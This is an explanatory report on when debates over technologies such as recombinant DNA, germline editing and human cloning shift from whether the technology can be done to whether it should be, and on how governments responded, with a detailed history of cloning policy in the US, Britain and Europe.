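# When technology controversies move from feasibility to desirability, and what follows

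## What does it mean to move from "can it be done" to "should it be done"?

Public arguments about a new technology usually mix two questions. The feasibility question is whether anyone can make the technology work, and how soon. The desirability question is whether anyone should develop or use it, assuming that they can. In many controversies there is a shift, the point when people stop arguing mainly about whether the technology will work and start arguing mainly about whether to allow it. A natural guess is that governments respond to the shift with laws or pauses, or else miss their chance and find the technology too embedded to restrain. This guess matters now because people are arguing about both questions for advanced AI, and only older technologies have histories long enough to test it.

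Most of the evidence comes from four of these cases. One is reproductive cloning, which means creating a child who is a genetic copy of an existing person. Biologists had discussed the idea for decades before 1996, when a Scottish team produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell.

Germline editing means changing DNA in eggs, sperm or embryos, and it counts as heritable when someone intends a pregnancy. In 2015, scientists writing in *Science* called for a moratorium on human germline editing. In Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars*, the law professor Hank Greely compared their call with earlier episodes.

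Gain-of-function research here means experiments expected to make a dangerous pathogen more transmissible or more harmful. The US government paused funding for some of it in October 2014 while it weighed the risks.

Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting more sunlight, for example with particles in the upper atmosphere. According to Herzog and Parson (2016), in *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*, some methods look cheap and could act within about a year, but they would do nothing about ocean acidification.

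### How the two questions lean on each other

The two questions are logically independent. A nerve agent may be easy to make and a cure for dementia out of reach, but neither fact determines whether we should want it. In practice, few people will debate the ethics of something they believe impossible, so doubts about feasibility are an easy way to postpone the ethical debate. In 1971, when the American press was full of stories about test-tube babies and genetic engineering, the editor of *Science*, Philip Abelson, dismissed talk of dire social consequences as "premature and unrealistic" and warned that it could lead to harmful restrictions on research. In *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, the historian Brandt (2025) quotes Abelson alongside the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, who wondered why anyone should spend much time on the ethics of the next century's findings.

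The ethical debate, though, starts when people believe a technology is coming, which can be long before anyone has shown that it works. The geneticist Hermann Muller was recommending human cloning as a way to multiply people of outstanding gifts in the late 1950s, some four decades before Dolly. The shift from "can" to "should" is therefore distinct from the demonstration, meaning the published result that convinces most experts that the contested thing is possible, and either may come first.

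Safety is partly a question of feasibility and partly one of desirability. A cloning method that leaves most of the offspring deformed does not yet work in any sense a parent would care about, and better technique might fix that. But better technique will not settle how much risk is acceptable or who may impose it on whom. Someone who objects to cloning on principle and someone who only thinks the method is immature can both call for a pause on safety grounds, and they will disagree about the pause only if the method gets safer.

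### The reply that it will come anyway

Arguing about whether a technology is desirable makes sense only if somebody can still act on the answer. Technological determinists deny this, because they believe new technologies arrive whatever people decide and the only choice left is how to adapt. An older version of this view is that technology develops according to its own logic. The version heard more often today is that restraint only changes who gets there first, because our rivals will not hold back.

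In the competitive version, people still choose, but they do so in a contest among firms and states where supposedly no player can safely stop. Whether that is so depends on who the rivals are, what they want and whether a pact among them could hold, all of which people can investigate case by case. Believing that a technology is inevitable can also help make it happen, as it did when chip makers planned around Moore's law, the forecast that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling. Promoters do not always believe in inevitability themselves. They may tell outsiders that nobody can stop a technology while telling one another how to avoid the mistakes of the last one. Testifying to a congressional panel in 1971, James Watson, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, called the belief that cloned babies were inevitable "laissez-faire nonsense", as Brandt recounts.

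Despite that criticism, the weaker claim still holds that people have more influence over a technology before investments, habits and dominant designs are established than afterwards.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge turned that observation into a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, control would be easy, but people know too little about the harms to justify it. By the time the harms are plain, Collingridge wrote, "control has become costly and slow". *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) works through the book's example of the car. In 1908, changing how people built and used cars would have been simple, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the lead in the petrol. The harms are now well known, but changing the cars is very hard.

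Technologies are hard to restrict at the late stage because of entrenchment, which means that users, investment and institutions have come to depend on them heavily. Collingridge attributed this to interdependence, since changing one mature technology means changing many others that have grown up with it. Edward Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* stresses the politics, because groups with an interest in the technology's survival organize to fight the controls.

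Collingridge thought that better forecasting was hopeless. His book recommended corrigibility, which means preferring decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct cheaply. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, describe related practices, such as keeping several options open and being wary of very large units with long lead times. Croy objects that corrigibility costs money, and that deciding how much to spend on it requires some idea of what may go wrong, which Collingridge says nobody has early on. In 1908, for example, nobody could have put a price on monitoring exhaust fumes. The objection seems right, but Croy's own solution also weakens the dilemma, because most technologies fall somewhere between total ignorance and knowledge that arrives too late. The electric car of 1990, for example, was new, yet people could predict a good deal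 about it.

Parson reaches a similar conclusion from four decades of environmental and safety regulation. New machines often carry familiar risks, because pollutants behave in known ways whatever emits them. Governments did begin cleaning up cars, though only after letting millions of dirty ones onto the roads. Parson also counts the risks of scientific research itself, as distinct from those of widely used products, among those that societies have managed relatively well. The dilemma therefore describes a strong tendency with a fair number of exceptions.

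In Collingridge's account, people lack knowledge of a technology's consequences early on. That also hardly affects objections that don't depend on consequences. Someone who thinks it wrong in itself to make a child as a copy of another person can object without waiting for data on how cloned children turn out.

A moratorium suspends an activity until a set date or until someone meets a stated condition. Scientists may adopt one voluntarily, a funder may impose one by withholding money, or a legislature may enact one. Herzog and Parson, who compared twelve moratoria, argue that anyone designing one must decide what it covers, who adopts it, whom it binds, and what will end it. When it ends, the activity may resume, with or without controls, or be banned. In this report, regulation means rules with legal force or conditions of funding, so it excludes public statements and voluntary pauses.

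### Recombinant DNA, 1971 to 1995

Recombinant DNA, the joining of genetic material from different organisms, went through nearly all of these stages within a few years.

The demonstration came in 1972, when Paul Berg's group at Stanford published a method for splicing DNA from different sources. They had inserted DNA from a bacterial virus and from the gut bacterium *E. coli* into the DNA of SV40, a monkey tumour virus, and planned to put the hybrid into cultured animal cells. In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer settled the question of feasibility, at least for microbes, by showing that bacteria would take in recombined DNA and copy it as they multiplied.

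The unease predated the publication. Berg had described the planned work in 1971 at a summer school in Erice, Sicily. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* recounts how about eighty people there sat up until around midnight over beer, arguing about hazards and prospects. The concern became formal at a Gordon Conference, a specialist meeting, in June 1973. The biologists Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll wrote to the president of the US National Academy of Sciences to ask for a committee on the risks.

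That committee, chaired by Berg, published a letter in July 1974 asking scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One gave bacteria genes for toxins, or for antibiotic resistance that they did not already have. The other linked DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* records that the letter did not ask scientists to defer splicing in ordinary animal DNA, but warned them not to do it lightly. The moratorium was narrow and would last until the hazards were better understood or there were adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading. The signatories also committed themselves to the pause. It had no legal force, but everyone complied, including researchers who thought it unnecessary. Herzog and Parson attribute this partly to real caution and partly to the wish to prevent clumsier rules from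 outside.

In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, with lawyers, officials and reporters present, to decide whether to lift the pause. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) recommended that most of the work go ahead behind barriers matched to the estimated risk. It set out four levels of containment, ranging from lab coats and no eating or smoking at the bench for minimal risk to air locks, negative pressure and a shower on the way out for high risk. Researchers working at the higher levels were also to use weakened bacteria and carrier DNA that could not easily multiply outside the laboratory. Some experiments were to stay off limits for the time being, including work with toxin genes or with DNA from highly dangerous microbes, and cultures of more than ten litres that could make harmful products.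 The participants wanted protection to be strictest at the start and expected to adjust it as they learned more. This comes close to what Collingridge would recommend in his book five years later.

In 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines for recombinant DNA research rather than binding regulations because it wanted to act quickly and keep the rules easy to change. Laboratories that depended on federal grants still had to follow them as a condition of funding. The guidelines were voluntary for companies, but most biotechnology firms followed them because they wanted to look prudent while Congress considered stricter bills. Within months, NIH was revising the guidelines as evidence mounted that the Asilomar scientists had overestimated the dangers. By the time Berg and Singer reviewed the episode in *The recombinant DNA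 controversy* (1995), most such experiments were unregulated and good high schools were teaching some of them.

An industry had also grown up, though more slowly than people had predicted. From the mid-1980s it produced an increasing number of hormones, vaccines and diagnostic tools, and later engineered food plants. Biological research had come to depend on the technique. By 1995 it was entrenched, since a government that wanted to ban it would have had to shut down much of biology.

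The people in this case partly escaped the Collingridge dilemma. They acted early, while they still knew little, and changed course easily when they knew more. But almost all the corrections loosened the rules, which researchers and firms wanted anyway. Nobody had to find out whether NIH could have tightened the rules in 1985 against a growing industry.

### What Asilomar left off its agenda

The meeting dealt with biohazards but did not take up the engineering of human beings or the wider ethics and law of genetic engineering. Shortly beforehand Kenneth Quade, a member of the public from Wisconsin, wrote to ask Berg whether laboratories might be producing human life by cloning or in artificial wombs by 1980. Berg replied that these matters were "not the subject of the conference". There was also no obvious person at the meeting to press the issue of biological weapons. Cobb (2025), in *The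 Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, notes that Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against such weapons and could have deepened the discussion of that threat, was absent.

Critics think this narrowed the debate. In Brandt's account, the moral debate came first, in the 1960s, when scientists and their opponents argued over eugenics, cloning and who would choose the traits of future people. After 1975 the American argument was mostly about escaped microbes and who should regulate laboratories. The city council and residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, fought Harvard and MIT scientists over these issues in 1976 and 1977. The older worry remained, and in March 1977 protesters took over the stage at a National Academy of Sciences forum chanting "We shall not be cloned". The historian Susan Wright, whom Brandt cites, is harsher about the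 official process and describes the years after 1975 as a move from prevention to "dismantling controls". If Brandt has the order right, recombinant DNA nearly reverses the expected sequence, because people argued about desirability before the technique was demonstrated and largely about safety afterward.

Berg and Singer answer that the omission was deliberate, because time was short and it was too early to consider such speculative applications. They add that by 1995 researchers had run millions of experiments without incident, and no one had documented a hazard to public health. Berg and Singer organised the meeting, so they had a stake in that conclusion, but Herzog and Parson, who had no such stake, conclude the same about laboratory research.

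The record supports the decision to relax the guidelines, but it doesn't answer the charge of narrowing, because whether scientists should have discussed human genetic engineering in 1975 does not depend on whether their bacteria turned out to be harmless. The argument that it was too early is more relevant, since nobody could edit an embryo then. But this repeats Abelson's argument, and it postpones the question until far more people have the tools. *Trust in Science* draws a parallel between the 1970s and the period after the gene-editing method CRISPR–Cas9 made it feasible to edit human embryos. Scientists followed the same steps, this time to discuss altering human beings: informal talks, a published call for a ban on certain uses and then a conference.

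## How can the shift be dated?

Brandt's history of recombinant DNA rests on the claim that Americans argued about the morality of genetic engineering in the 1960s and mostly about escaped microbes after 1975. Historians tend to support such claims with quotations, but a few quotations will support almost any date, because in nearly any year of a long controversy some people argue that the thing cannot be done and others that it should not be. To test a claim that the debate shifted in a particular year, we have to count how many participants made each kind of argument before and after it.

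### Counting frames

Researchers who study the press date the shift with frame analysis. A frame is the aspect of an issue that a text makes central, such as scientific progress, risk or morality. Three newspapers can report the same cloning experiment accurately, one as a medical advance, another as a hazard and the third as an insult to human dignity. *Biochar in the UK Print News Media*, a study of coverage of a charcoal-like soil additive, divides a frame into three specific parts that coders can look for: a diagnosis of a problem, a reason to act on it and a recommended solution.

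The analyst first collects texts, usually every article from chosen newspapers and years that contains certain search terms. Coders then define the frames, try the definitions on a sample and revise them until they can apply them consistently. They read each article, or a random selection if there are too many, and record its main frame or, in many studies, every frame it contains. They then plot each frame's share of the articles by year or by phase. Shares are more useful than totals because events cause jumps in the number of articles. If we sorted the frames into those about feasibility and those about desirability, we would date the shift to when the desirability share overtook the feasibility share and stayed ahead.

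Takeda, Komata and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative analysis of media coverage concerning the social implications*, applied the method to three decades of Japanese reporting on genetic modification, regenerative medicine and brain science. They collected 37,009 articles from four national newspapers and coded a random sample of 1,805 for seven frames. The "instrumental science" frame, which presents a technology as a useful tool, appeared in 56% of the articles on genetic modification up to 1996 but in only 23% of those from 1997 to 2002. The share was back to 50% by 2014, so the earlier drop does not show that the Japanese press moved permanently from promise to doubt in about 1997.

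An earlier text-mining study that Takeda and colleagues cite covers articles from 1984 to 2006. In the late 1990s, the articles shifted from medical and industrial uses of genetic modification to genetically modified food, and their tone changed from positive to negative at the same time. Much of the apparent shift may therefore have been a change of subject, with few people changing their minds about the medical uses. The three fields in the 2025 study also moved independently, so the date of a shift in one technology is a poor guide to the date in another.

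The dates are only as good as the coding. As a check, two coders read the same 200 articles separately. The usual measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement they would reach by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.83 for the useful-tool frame, which is high, but 0.44 for "juggernaut science", the idea that nobody can stop technical progress. Kappa is lower when a frame is rare. If two coders each find a frame in 4 articles out of 100, they would agree on about 92 by chance, so agreeing on 96 gives a kappa of only about 0.5. Gwet's AC1, a measure that rarity affects less, was 0.96 for the juggernaut frame. Takeda and colleagues still advise caution with that frame. A small rise in such a rare frame could easily be due to coding errors rather than a change in newspaper coverage.

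Geoengineering followed a different pattern. Leading English-language newspapers ran 181 articles mainly about it between 2002 and 2011, counting carbon removal as well as solar geoengineering, and all but three appeared in 2006 or later. In 2006 much of the coverage presented a clever technical fix, and no article discussed who should govern the technology. By 2011, 43% did. But moral objections were already prominent in 2006, when writers asked whether people should tinker with nature at all and whether the prospect of a fix would distract governments from cutting emissions. The later discussion of institutions therefore did not mark the start of debate about desirability.

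Porter and Hulme (2013), in *The emergence of the geoengineering debate in the UK print media*, expected to find frames specific to geoengineering. The seven frames they found, including innovation, risk, morality and justice, were general enough to fit many other issues. Researchers can therefore use the same categories to compare technologies, even if the shift happens at different dates.

Press coverage is also partly a result of what governments do. *Framing science* (Nisbet, Brossard and Kroepsch, 2003) allowed for this by tracking attention and sources in *New York Times* and *Washington Post* articles on stem cells from 1975 to 2001 through successive stages of scientific, political and policy development. *Attention Cycles and Frames in the Plant Biotechnology Debate* (Nisbet and Huge, 2006) observes that attention and framing "both reflect and shape" where an issue is decided and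 by whom. The number of articles about governing geoengineering rose sharply in 2010, the year a United Nations biodiversity conference took up the subject. If we treated that rise as the shift and concluded that official action followed it, we would reverse cause and effect.

### Specialists, officials and the public

Newspapers also represent only some of the participants in a controversy. Scientists led the discussion of human genetic engineering in the 1950s, theologians challenged their aims in the mid-1960s, and a US presidential commission took up the subject in the 1980s. Dating the debate from official reports would put its start about two decades later than dating it from the theologians' writings.

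The general public may join the debate even later, or not at all. Researchers and diplomats have been arguing about solar geoengineering for years, yet according to *Exposure to climate change information predicts public support for solar geoengineering*, most people know little about the main method and often express concern once they hear of it. A survey on such a subject largely records how people react to the description they have just read, so it is weak evidence that they were already debating it.

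Dates differ by place as well. *Media frame development of direct air capture 2011–2023* traces newspaper coverage of machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air. The European papers ran their first article in 2011, and the North American papers ran theirs in 2015.

The kind of restraint determines which audience's date matters. The biologists who paused some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 needed to convince only one another. A funding agency can halt research that most voters have never heard of, whereas a law needs legislators, who may not act until public opinion shifts. Anyone who claims that "the debate" shifted in a particular year should therefore specify whose debate they mean.

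### Debates that turn back

Giving the shift a single date also assumes that it goes only one way. Tsjalling Swierstra and Arie Rip, who studied recurring patterns of argument about new technologies, found that it often reverses. Promoters begin with the benefits they expect. Critics reply with questions about justice and what a good life with the technology would be. Eventually the argument tends to return to risks that experts can estimate and regulators can manage. Throughout, the default is to argue from consequences, so that a new technology is "deemed desirable, or not, because its consequences are desirable, or not" (Swierstra and Rip, quoted in de Jong, 2025, *Ethics Readiness of Technology*).

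In *Playing God?* (2002), the sociologist John Evans argued that American debate over human genetic engineering narrowed from ends to means. He based this on a systematic analysis of the literature from 1958 to 1995 and on texts and interviews from a government commission and a United Methodist Church commission.

Evans calls a debate "thick" when people argue about ends and means together, for instance by asking whether medicine should aim to redesign our descendants. In a "thin" debate, people take the ends as given and ask which means serve them best. The accepted ends were doing good, avoiding harm, respecting people's autonomy, and justice. People in a thin debate might ask whether a gene therapy is safe enough and whether patients have consented to it, but not whether the whole project is worthwhile.

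Evans attributes the change to a contest between professions. When theologians began to question the goals of genetic research, scientists feared losing authority over it. They moved the debate into government advisory commissions, which preferred calculating means to debating goals. Bioethics developed as the profession that supplied the calculations, and *What is Bioethics?*, a short account by Evans, gives most weight to the state's demand for its work in the 1970s and 1980s. Officials probably wanted thin arguments because citizens disagree about ultimate values, and an agency can defend a decision more easily by pointing to safety or consent, which nearly everyone accepts. In a project summary for the Louisville Institute, Evans reported that secular arguments from duty had become marginal along with religious ones.

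The philosopher Juho Ritola, in a 2003 review of *Playing God?*, praised the data but found the central distinction between thick and thin debate unclear. Evans often seems to equate thick debate with the view that acts are right or wrong in themselves, and thin debate with judging acts by their consequences. Yet people who care only about consequences can still argue about which ends are worth pursuing. Ritola also thought that some arguments may have faded because they were poor, a less sinister explanation than a contest over professional territory. For example, nobody had said clearly what "playing God" meant, and on some readings people do it every day. Both objections affect the dating, because coders must be able to tell thick arguments from thin ones to say when one gave way to the other.

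*The Human Gene Editing Debate* (Evans, 2020) describes another way a moral debate can fade. In this account, the argument lost energy because the most controversial uses came to look impossible, and it revived when CRISPR made them look possible again, with "the feel of the HGE debate of the 1960s" (HGE is human genetic engineering). This is compatible with Evans's earlier book, in which people keep debating but ask smaller questions, whereas in the later one many stop debating. A count of frames could show the narrowing but miss the drop in participation, because shares don't measure how much people are writing, so we also need the total number of publications.

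### Arguing about things that may never exist

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) raised the most serious objection to treating moral debate as a sign of progress. In *If and Then*, writing about nanotechnology and human enhancement, he described how a single sentence can slide from a development that may be possible to a consequence that demands attention now. For example, it is fair to say that if we could ever end ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. In the shortened version, anyone who questions research on ageing today is already complicit in murder. This version leaves out the "if", and with it any interest in whether the research could succeed.

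Nordmann contrasts this with the warning that the Netherlands will be under water within decades if global warming continues. People responded with questions about the present, such as whether the trend would continue and whether they could stop it, rather than devising an ethics for a flooded country.

Nordmann objects partly because ethical concern is scarce, and directing it at remote prospects leaves less for technologies that are already changing people's lives. In *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, Nordmann later gave the example of fracking, an old idea that surprised policymakers who expected future energy to come from the latest research.

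Extensive newspaper coverage of a technology's ethics can also mislead us about when the shift happened, because we may conclude that people have settled the question of feasibility when they have only skipped it.

Lucivero, Swierstra and Boenink (2011), in *Assessing Expectations*, agree that ethicists should not take promises about a technology on trust, but they think it is not enough to check whether the technology is possible. A promise usually contains three claims, and each needs its own test. The developers of a home fertility test, for instance, claimed that a chip could assess sperm reliably, that men would find testing at home less awkward, and that it would help the many couples who seek treatment for childlessness. Lucivero and colleagues accept that claims about feasibility are often too speculative, but they think claims about desirability lack imagination, because people tend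 to assume that moral views will stay the same while everything else changes.

Soon after publishing *Playing God?*, Evans concluded that the more controversial kinds of genetic engineering would always be impossible and moved on to other subjects. CRISPR arrived about ten years later. Evans now thinks it unwise to bet against human ingenuity, and adds that a society defines itself partly by saying what it would never do, even if nobody can do it yet. The episode shows that waiting for experts to declare something feasible can leave very little time. It does not prove that remote prospects generally deserve attention, since people forget the ones that came to nothing. De Jong adds that a possibility with vast effects may deserve attention even if it is unlikely.

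Nordmann accepts thought experiments, provided that everyone treats them as hypothetical. Armin Grunwald, who has also written on the ethics of nanotechnology, takes a middle position. He thinks speculation has a place in thinking about future technologies but should not be presented as applied ethics. De Jong would match the questions to the maturity of the technology. While it is still uncertain, ethicists would examine who is promoting which vision and what values it contains, and they would turn to particular consequences as these become clearer. The critics and defenders of early debate disagree less than it first appears, since hardly anyone on either side wants to forbid it. Nordmann's warning about the missing "if" still holds, so the amount of debate about a technology should not be taken as evidence that it works.

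### Three dates for each technology

For cloning, germline editing, gain-of-function research and geoengineering, it is therefore better to record three dates separately:

- The first serious desirability debate, when specialists disagree in public about whether anyone should develop or use the technology. A lone prophecy or a novel is not enough.
- The demonstration, dated by the publication that convinced most experts.
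- The point at which desirability dominates, when most of the argument takes it for granted that the technology works, or soon will, and turns on whether to allow it.

The last of these, the shift itself, is usually the hardest to date. Counts of frames help where researchers have made them. Elsewhere the evidence is what people wrote and said at the time, and it is more honest to give a range of years than a single year. The date when desirability becomes the dominant question is specific to an audience, and a controversy may have several such dates or none. Arguments about safety count towards desirability only when they are about how much risk to accept. Laws and moratoria cannot be evidence of the shift, because the purpose is to find out whether they came before or after it.

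Recombinant DNA is an example. On Brandt's account, the first serious debate took place in the 1960s, and the demonstration came in 1972 and 1973. Specialists came to argue mainly about desirability sometime between the Gordon Conference of June 1973 and the Asilomar meeting of February 1975, though only about how much laboratory risk to accept. The pause of July 1974 falls within that range, so it is hard to say that the shift came before the pause, even in this unusually well-documented case.

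## What happened with human cloning?

People argued for some thirty years about whether to clone humans before anyone had cloned an adult mammal. In *A crisis in evolution*, a mid-1960s essay for *New Scientist*, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg counted "clonal" reproduction among the problems that biologists were about to solve. A researcher would replace an egg's nucleus, which holds nearly all of the cell's DNA, with the nucleus of an adult's body cell. This had sometimes worked in amphibians, but nobody had yet tried it in a mammal. Lederberg thought that cloning might help parents avoid hereditary disease and that clones might learn faster from one another. He wanted political leaders to plan for such changes.

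The first serious debate about whether human cloning was desirable took place between about 1966 and 1971. Lederberg (1966), in *Experimental Genetics and Human Evolution*, asked why, if someone had superior genes, people should not copy those genes directly instead of letting sexual reproduction shuffle them. The theologian Paul Ramsey and the physician Leon Kass replied that this would turn having children into a kind of manufacture. James Watson (1971), in *Moving Toward the Clonal Man*, warned readers of *The Atlantic* that if they put off thinking about the question, they might one day no longer have a choice.

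In 1972, the debate over human cloning was still among specialists. In the Congressional Research Service's *Genetic Engineering* (1972), written for a House subcommittee, James McCullough wrote that the loudest criticism came from biomedical researchers, ethicists and philosophers, and not yet from the general public. He also reported that cloning people was "not now possible". According to *The New Biology* (1972), an article in *Reason* magazine, Lederberg thought it was only a few years off.

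The public heard about human cloning in 1978 through a hoax. The science journalist David Rorvik published *In His Image*, which he presented as the true story of a millionaire who had paid for a clone of himself, by then a healthy toddler. Biologists replied that nobody could do this, and some told Congress so at a hearing that spring. Rorvik had cited the research of a British embryologist, who sued, and in 1981 a federal judge declared the book a hoax. The book had brought cloning to a mass audience, but scientists often told that audience not to worry.

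### From "biologically impossible" to Dolly

Experts grew more doubtful in the 1980s. James McGrath and Davor Solter, at the Wistar Institute in Philadelphia, tried to reproduce a 1981 report of cloned mice and failed. In 1984 they wrote in *Science* that cloning mammals by simple nuclear transfer was "biologically impossible" (quoted by Philippidis in *Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News*). Most biologists and ethicists lost interest, much as Evans describes for human genetic engineering in general.

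Livestock researchers carried on. McGrath and Solter had put their nuclei into fertilised eggs. The Danish embryologist Steen Willadsen used unfertilised eggs and produced lambs, though only from the cells of early embryos. Ian Wilmut, at the Roslin Institute near Edinburgh, heard about this work, visited Willadsen and then raised commercial money for his own project. Wilmut was not trying to clone people. García-Sancho, in *Animal breeding in the age of biotechnology*, describes Wilmut's experiment as one step in a long tradition of breeding research in Edinburgh.

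The method is somatic-cell nuclear transfer. A somatic cell is any body cell other than an egg or sperm. Wilmut's team took udder cells from a six-year-old ewe and starved them in culture until they stopped dividing. They removed the nucleus from an unfertilised egg from a ewe of another breed and placed an udder cell against the egg. Electric pulses then fused the two and made the egg develop as if a sperm had fertilised it. If an embryo formed, the team transferred it to a surrogate ewe. Biology Pages' *Can Humans Be Cloned?* notes that the copy is not quite exact, because the mitochondria, which carry a few genes of their own, come from the egg.

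The textbook supplement *Genomic Equivalence and Cloning* reports that the team started with 434 eggs, fused 277 of them successfully, and produced one surviving lamb. Most of the losses came early, as only 29 of the 277 fused eggs grew into embryos fit to transfer, and those went into 13 ewes. The success rate was therefore 0.4% per fused egg but about 3% per transferred embryo. The second figure matters more for anyone considering the procedure in women, and it was still very poor.

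Dolly, the cloned sheep, was born on 5 July 1996, and the news came out in late February 1997. Her birth demonstrated cloning in only one sheep, but hardly anyone afterwards argued that human biology made human cloning impossible in principle.

### Washington responds

On 24 February, President Clinton asked the National Bioethics Advisory Commission to report within ninety days, and on 4 March he barred federal funding for human cloning. An earlier ban on funding embryo research already covered much of this, but it did not explicitly cover embryos meant for implantation and did not bind every federal agency (Clinton, 1997, *Memorandum on the Prohibition on Federal Funding for Cloning of Human Beings*). Harold Varmus, the director of NIH, told reporters that the order should calm fears of "nightmarish possibilities that are extremely unlikely" and give the commission time to think (Los Angeles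 Times, *Clinton Bans U.S. Funds for Human Cloning Research*).

Clinton also asked privately funded researchers to hold off on cloning humans. According to Herzog and Parson, the Biotechnology Industry Organization agreed at once, and in the same letter urged him to oppose hastily drafted laws that might restrict valuable research on cells. The industry gave up little by agreeing, because its business did not include cloning babies, though it might include cloning cells.

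The debate shifted from feasibility to desirability in those few days. Cameron (2017), who later advised the US delegation at the United Nations, recalls that most of the press led with the "brave new world" that Dolly seemed to promise and treated the technology itself as secondary. This is an insider's impression, not a count of how stories were framed, but the official record is consistent with it. Within two weeks, politicians, bishops and biologists were nearly all arguing about whether to permit human cloning, and they assumed that somebody would soon be able to try it. The funding ban came so quickly that we cannot meaningfully say the shift came first. The older debate preceded both and had left officials with a ready set of objections.

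### Why the commission rested its case on safety

In June 1997, the National Bioethics Advisory Commission concluded in *Recommendations of the Commission* (1997) that it was "at this time" morally unacceptable for anyone to try to create a child by somatic-cell nuclear transfer. Its members agreed on this because the technique was unsafe for the fetus and the child. They also discussed possible psychological harm to a child with a diminished sense of individuality, the treatment of people as objects, and a new eugenics, but did not reach a verdict on these concerns. They left open whether the country should eventually allow cloning or ban it permanently.

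The commission had reasons besides the ninety-day deadline to focus on safety. Some religious thinkers held that cloning a child was wrong in itself, while others thought it might be justifiable under strict rules. The commissioners also took seriously the claim that how people have children is their own affair, so the state needs strong grounds to interfere. Nearly everyone accepted physical danger to the child as such a ground. Evans would expect a government commission to focus on safety, and critics noticed this at the time. Pat Mooney, whose campaign group is now called ETC Group, complained that the commission had reduced a broad moral debate "solely to a question of safety for mother and embryo".

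Based on its reasoning, the commission asked Congress to ban attempts to create a cloned child, with the ban expiring after three to five years unless Congress renewed it. It also wanted the law not to interfere with research on animals, DNA and cell lines. Clinton sent Congress a bill for a five-year ban along these lines, and several scientific societies adopted voluntary moratoria of the same length.

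A safety argument against cloning weakens as the technique improves. In 2002, the President's Council on Bioethics, appointed by George W. Bush, tried to address this weakness with two arguments. Its executive director explained them in *To Clone or Not to Clone*, published by CBHD, a Christian bioethics centre. One was that even after good results in other mammals, the first human attempts would still be experiments on a child and a pregnant woman, at unknown risk. The other was that cloning would be unjust to the child even if it turned out to be safe. The first argument seems too broad, since it would also have ruled out the first attempts at IVF. The second does not depend on the state of the technology, which makes agreement harder in a divided country.

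### How research cloning blocked a federal ban

Early in 1998 a physicist named Richard Seed announced that he would clone a human being before Congress could stop him. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, responded that it already had authority over human cloning, so any attempt without its permission would be illegal. In a letter that October, sent only to the boards that review research on human subjects, it added that it would refuse permission because of "major unresolved safety questions". Herzog and Parson found that nobody had challenged the FDA's claim of authority, which means no court had tested it.

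Congress, meanwhile, considered bills but could not pass any, because the same technique had a second use. Researchers hoped to grow replacement tissue from stem cells that match the person who supplied the nucleus. A scientist can get these cells by making a cloned embryo and letting it grow for about five days, but extracting them destroys the embryo.

Legislators who regarded an embryo as a human life wanted to ban making cloned embryos for any purpose, while those who favoured the research wanted to ban only transferring them to a womb. Each group preferred no law to the other's. Opponents of the narrower ban called such bills "clone-and-kill" because anyone who made a cloned embryo would be forbidden to let it live. Supporters of the research thought the wider ban would make promising medicine a crime.

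The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States*, part of a report that argues for a complete ban, records how Congress handled the issue. In early 1998 drug companies, medical associations and research groups campaigned against a Senate bill to criminalise all human cloning, and it was blocked by a filibuster. The House passed a complete ban in July 2001, by 265 to 162, and again in 2003, but the Senate voted on neither. In 2007 the House rejected a bill to ban only reproductive cloning, by 204 to 213. Most of the members who voted against it presumably opposed reproductive cloning too.

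When Gallup first asked Americans about cloning humans, in 2001, 88% called it morally wrong and 7% called it morally acceptable. The share calling it acceptable has stayed below 20% since. Opinion that lopsided usually produces a law, but the opposition was to cloned children, and the bills also had to address embryos, on which Americans were split.

Several states passed their own laws. In 2015, The New Atlantis counted seven states that banned all human cloning and ten that banned only reproductive cloning. More than half of all states had no law on the subject.

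### Britain, Europe and the United Nations

Some countries had legislated on cloning before Dolly was born. Germany outlawed it in its embryo protection law of 1990, on moral grounds and with its own history of eugenics in mind. Britain's embryo law of the same year forbade replacing the nucleus of an embryo's cell, but Dolly's makers had replaced the nucleus of an egg. In November 2001 a court held that the British law did not cover embryos made this way, so reproductive cloning was apparently legal there.

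Parliament closed the gap within weeks. The Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001 made it a crime, with up to ten years in prison, to place in a woman an embryo created by any means other than fertilisation. Earlier that year Britain had become the first country to explicitly permit research cloning, under licence. Parliament could separate the two uses because in 1990 it had allowed research on embryos up to fourteen days old and set up an authority to license it. Reproductive cloning is still a crime under the broader rule that replaced the 2001 Act in 2008, which allows clinics to transfer only embryos from ordinary eggs and sperm, with a later exception for preventing mitochondrial disease.

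The Council of Europe, which has many more members than the European Union, got agreement by leaving "human being" undefined. Its 1998 protocol prohibits creating "a human being genetically identical to another human being", and each state decides for itself what the term means. The Netherlands declared that it means someone who has been born. Even so, neither Britain nor Germany signed the convention to which the protocol belongs. Broadly, the convention was too strict on embryos for Britain and too lax for Germany. In *Gene Regime*, Fukuyama (2002) counted 24 countries that had banned reproductive cloning by November 2001.

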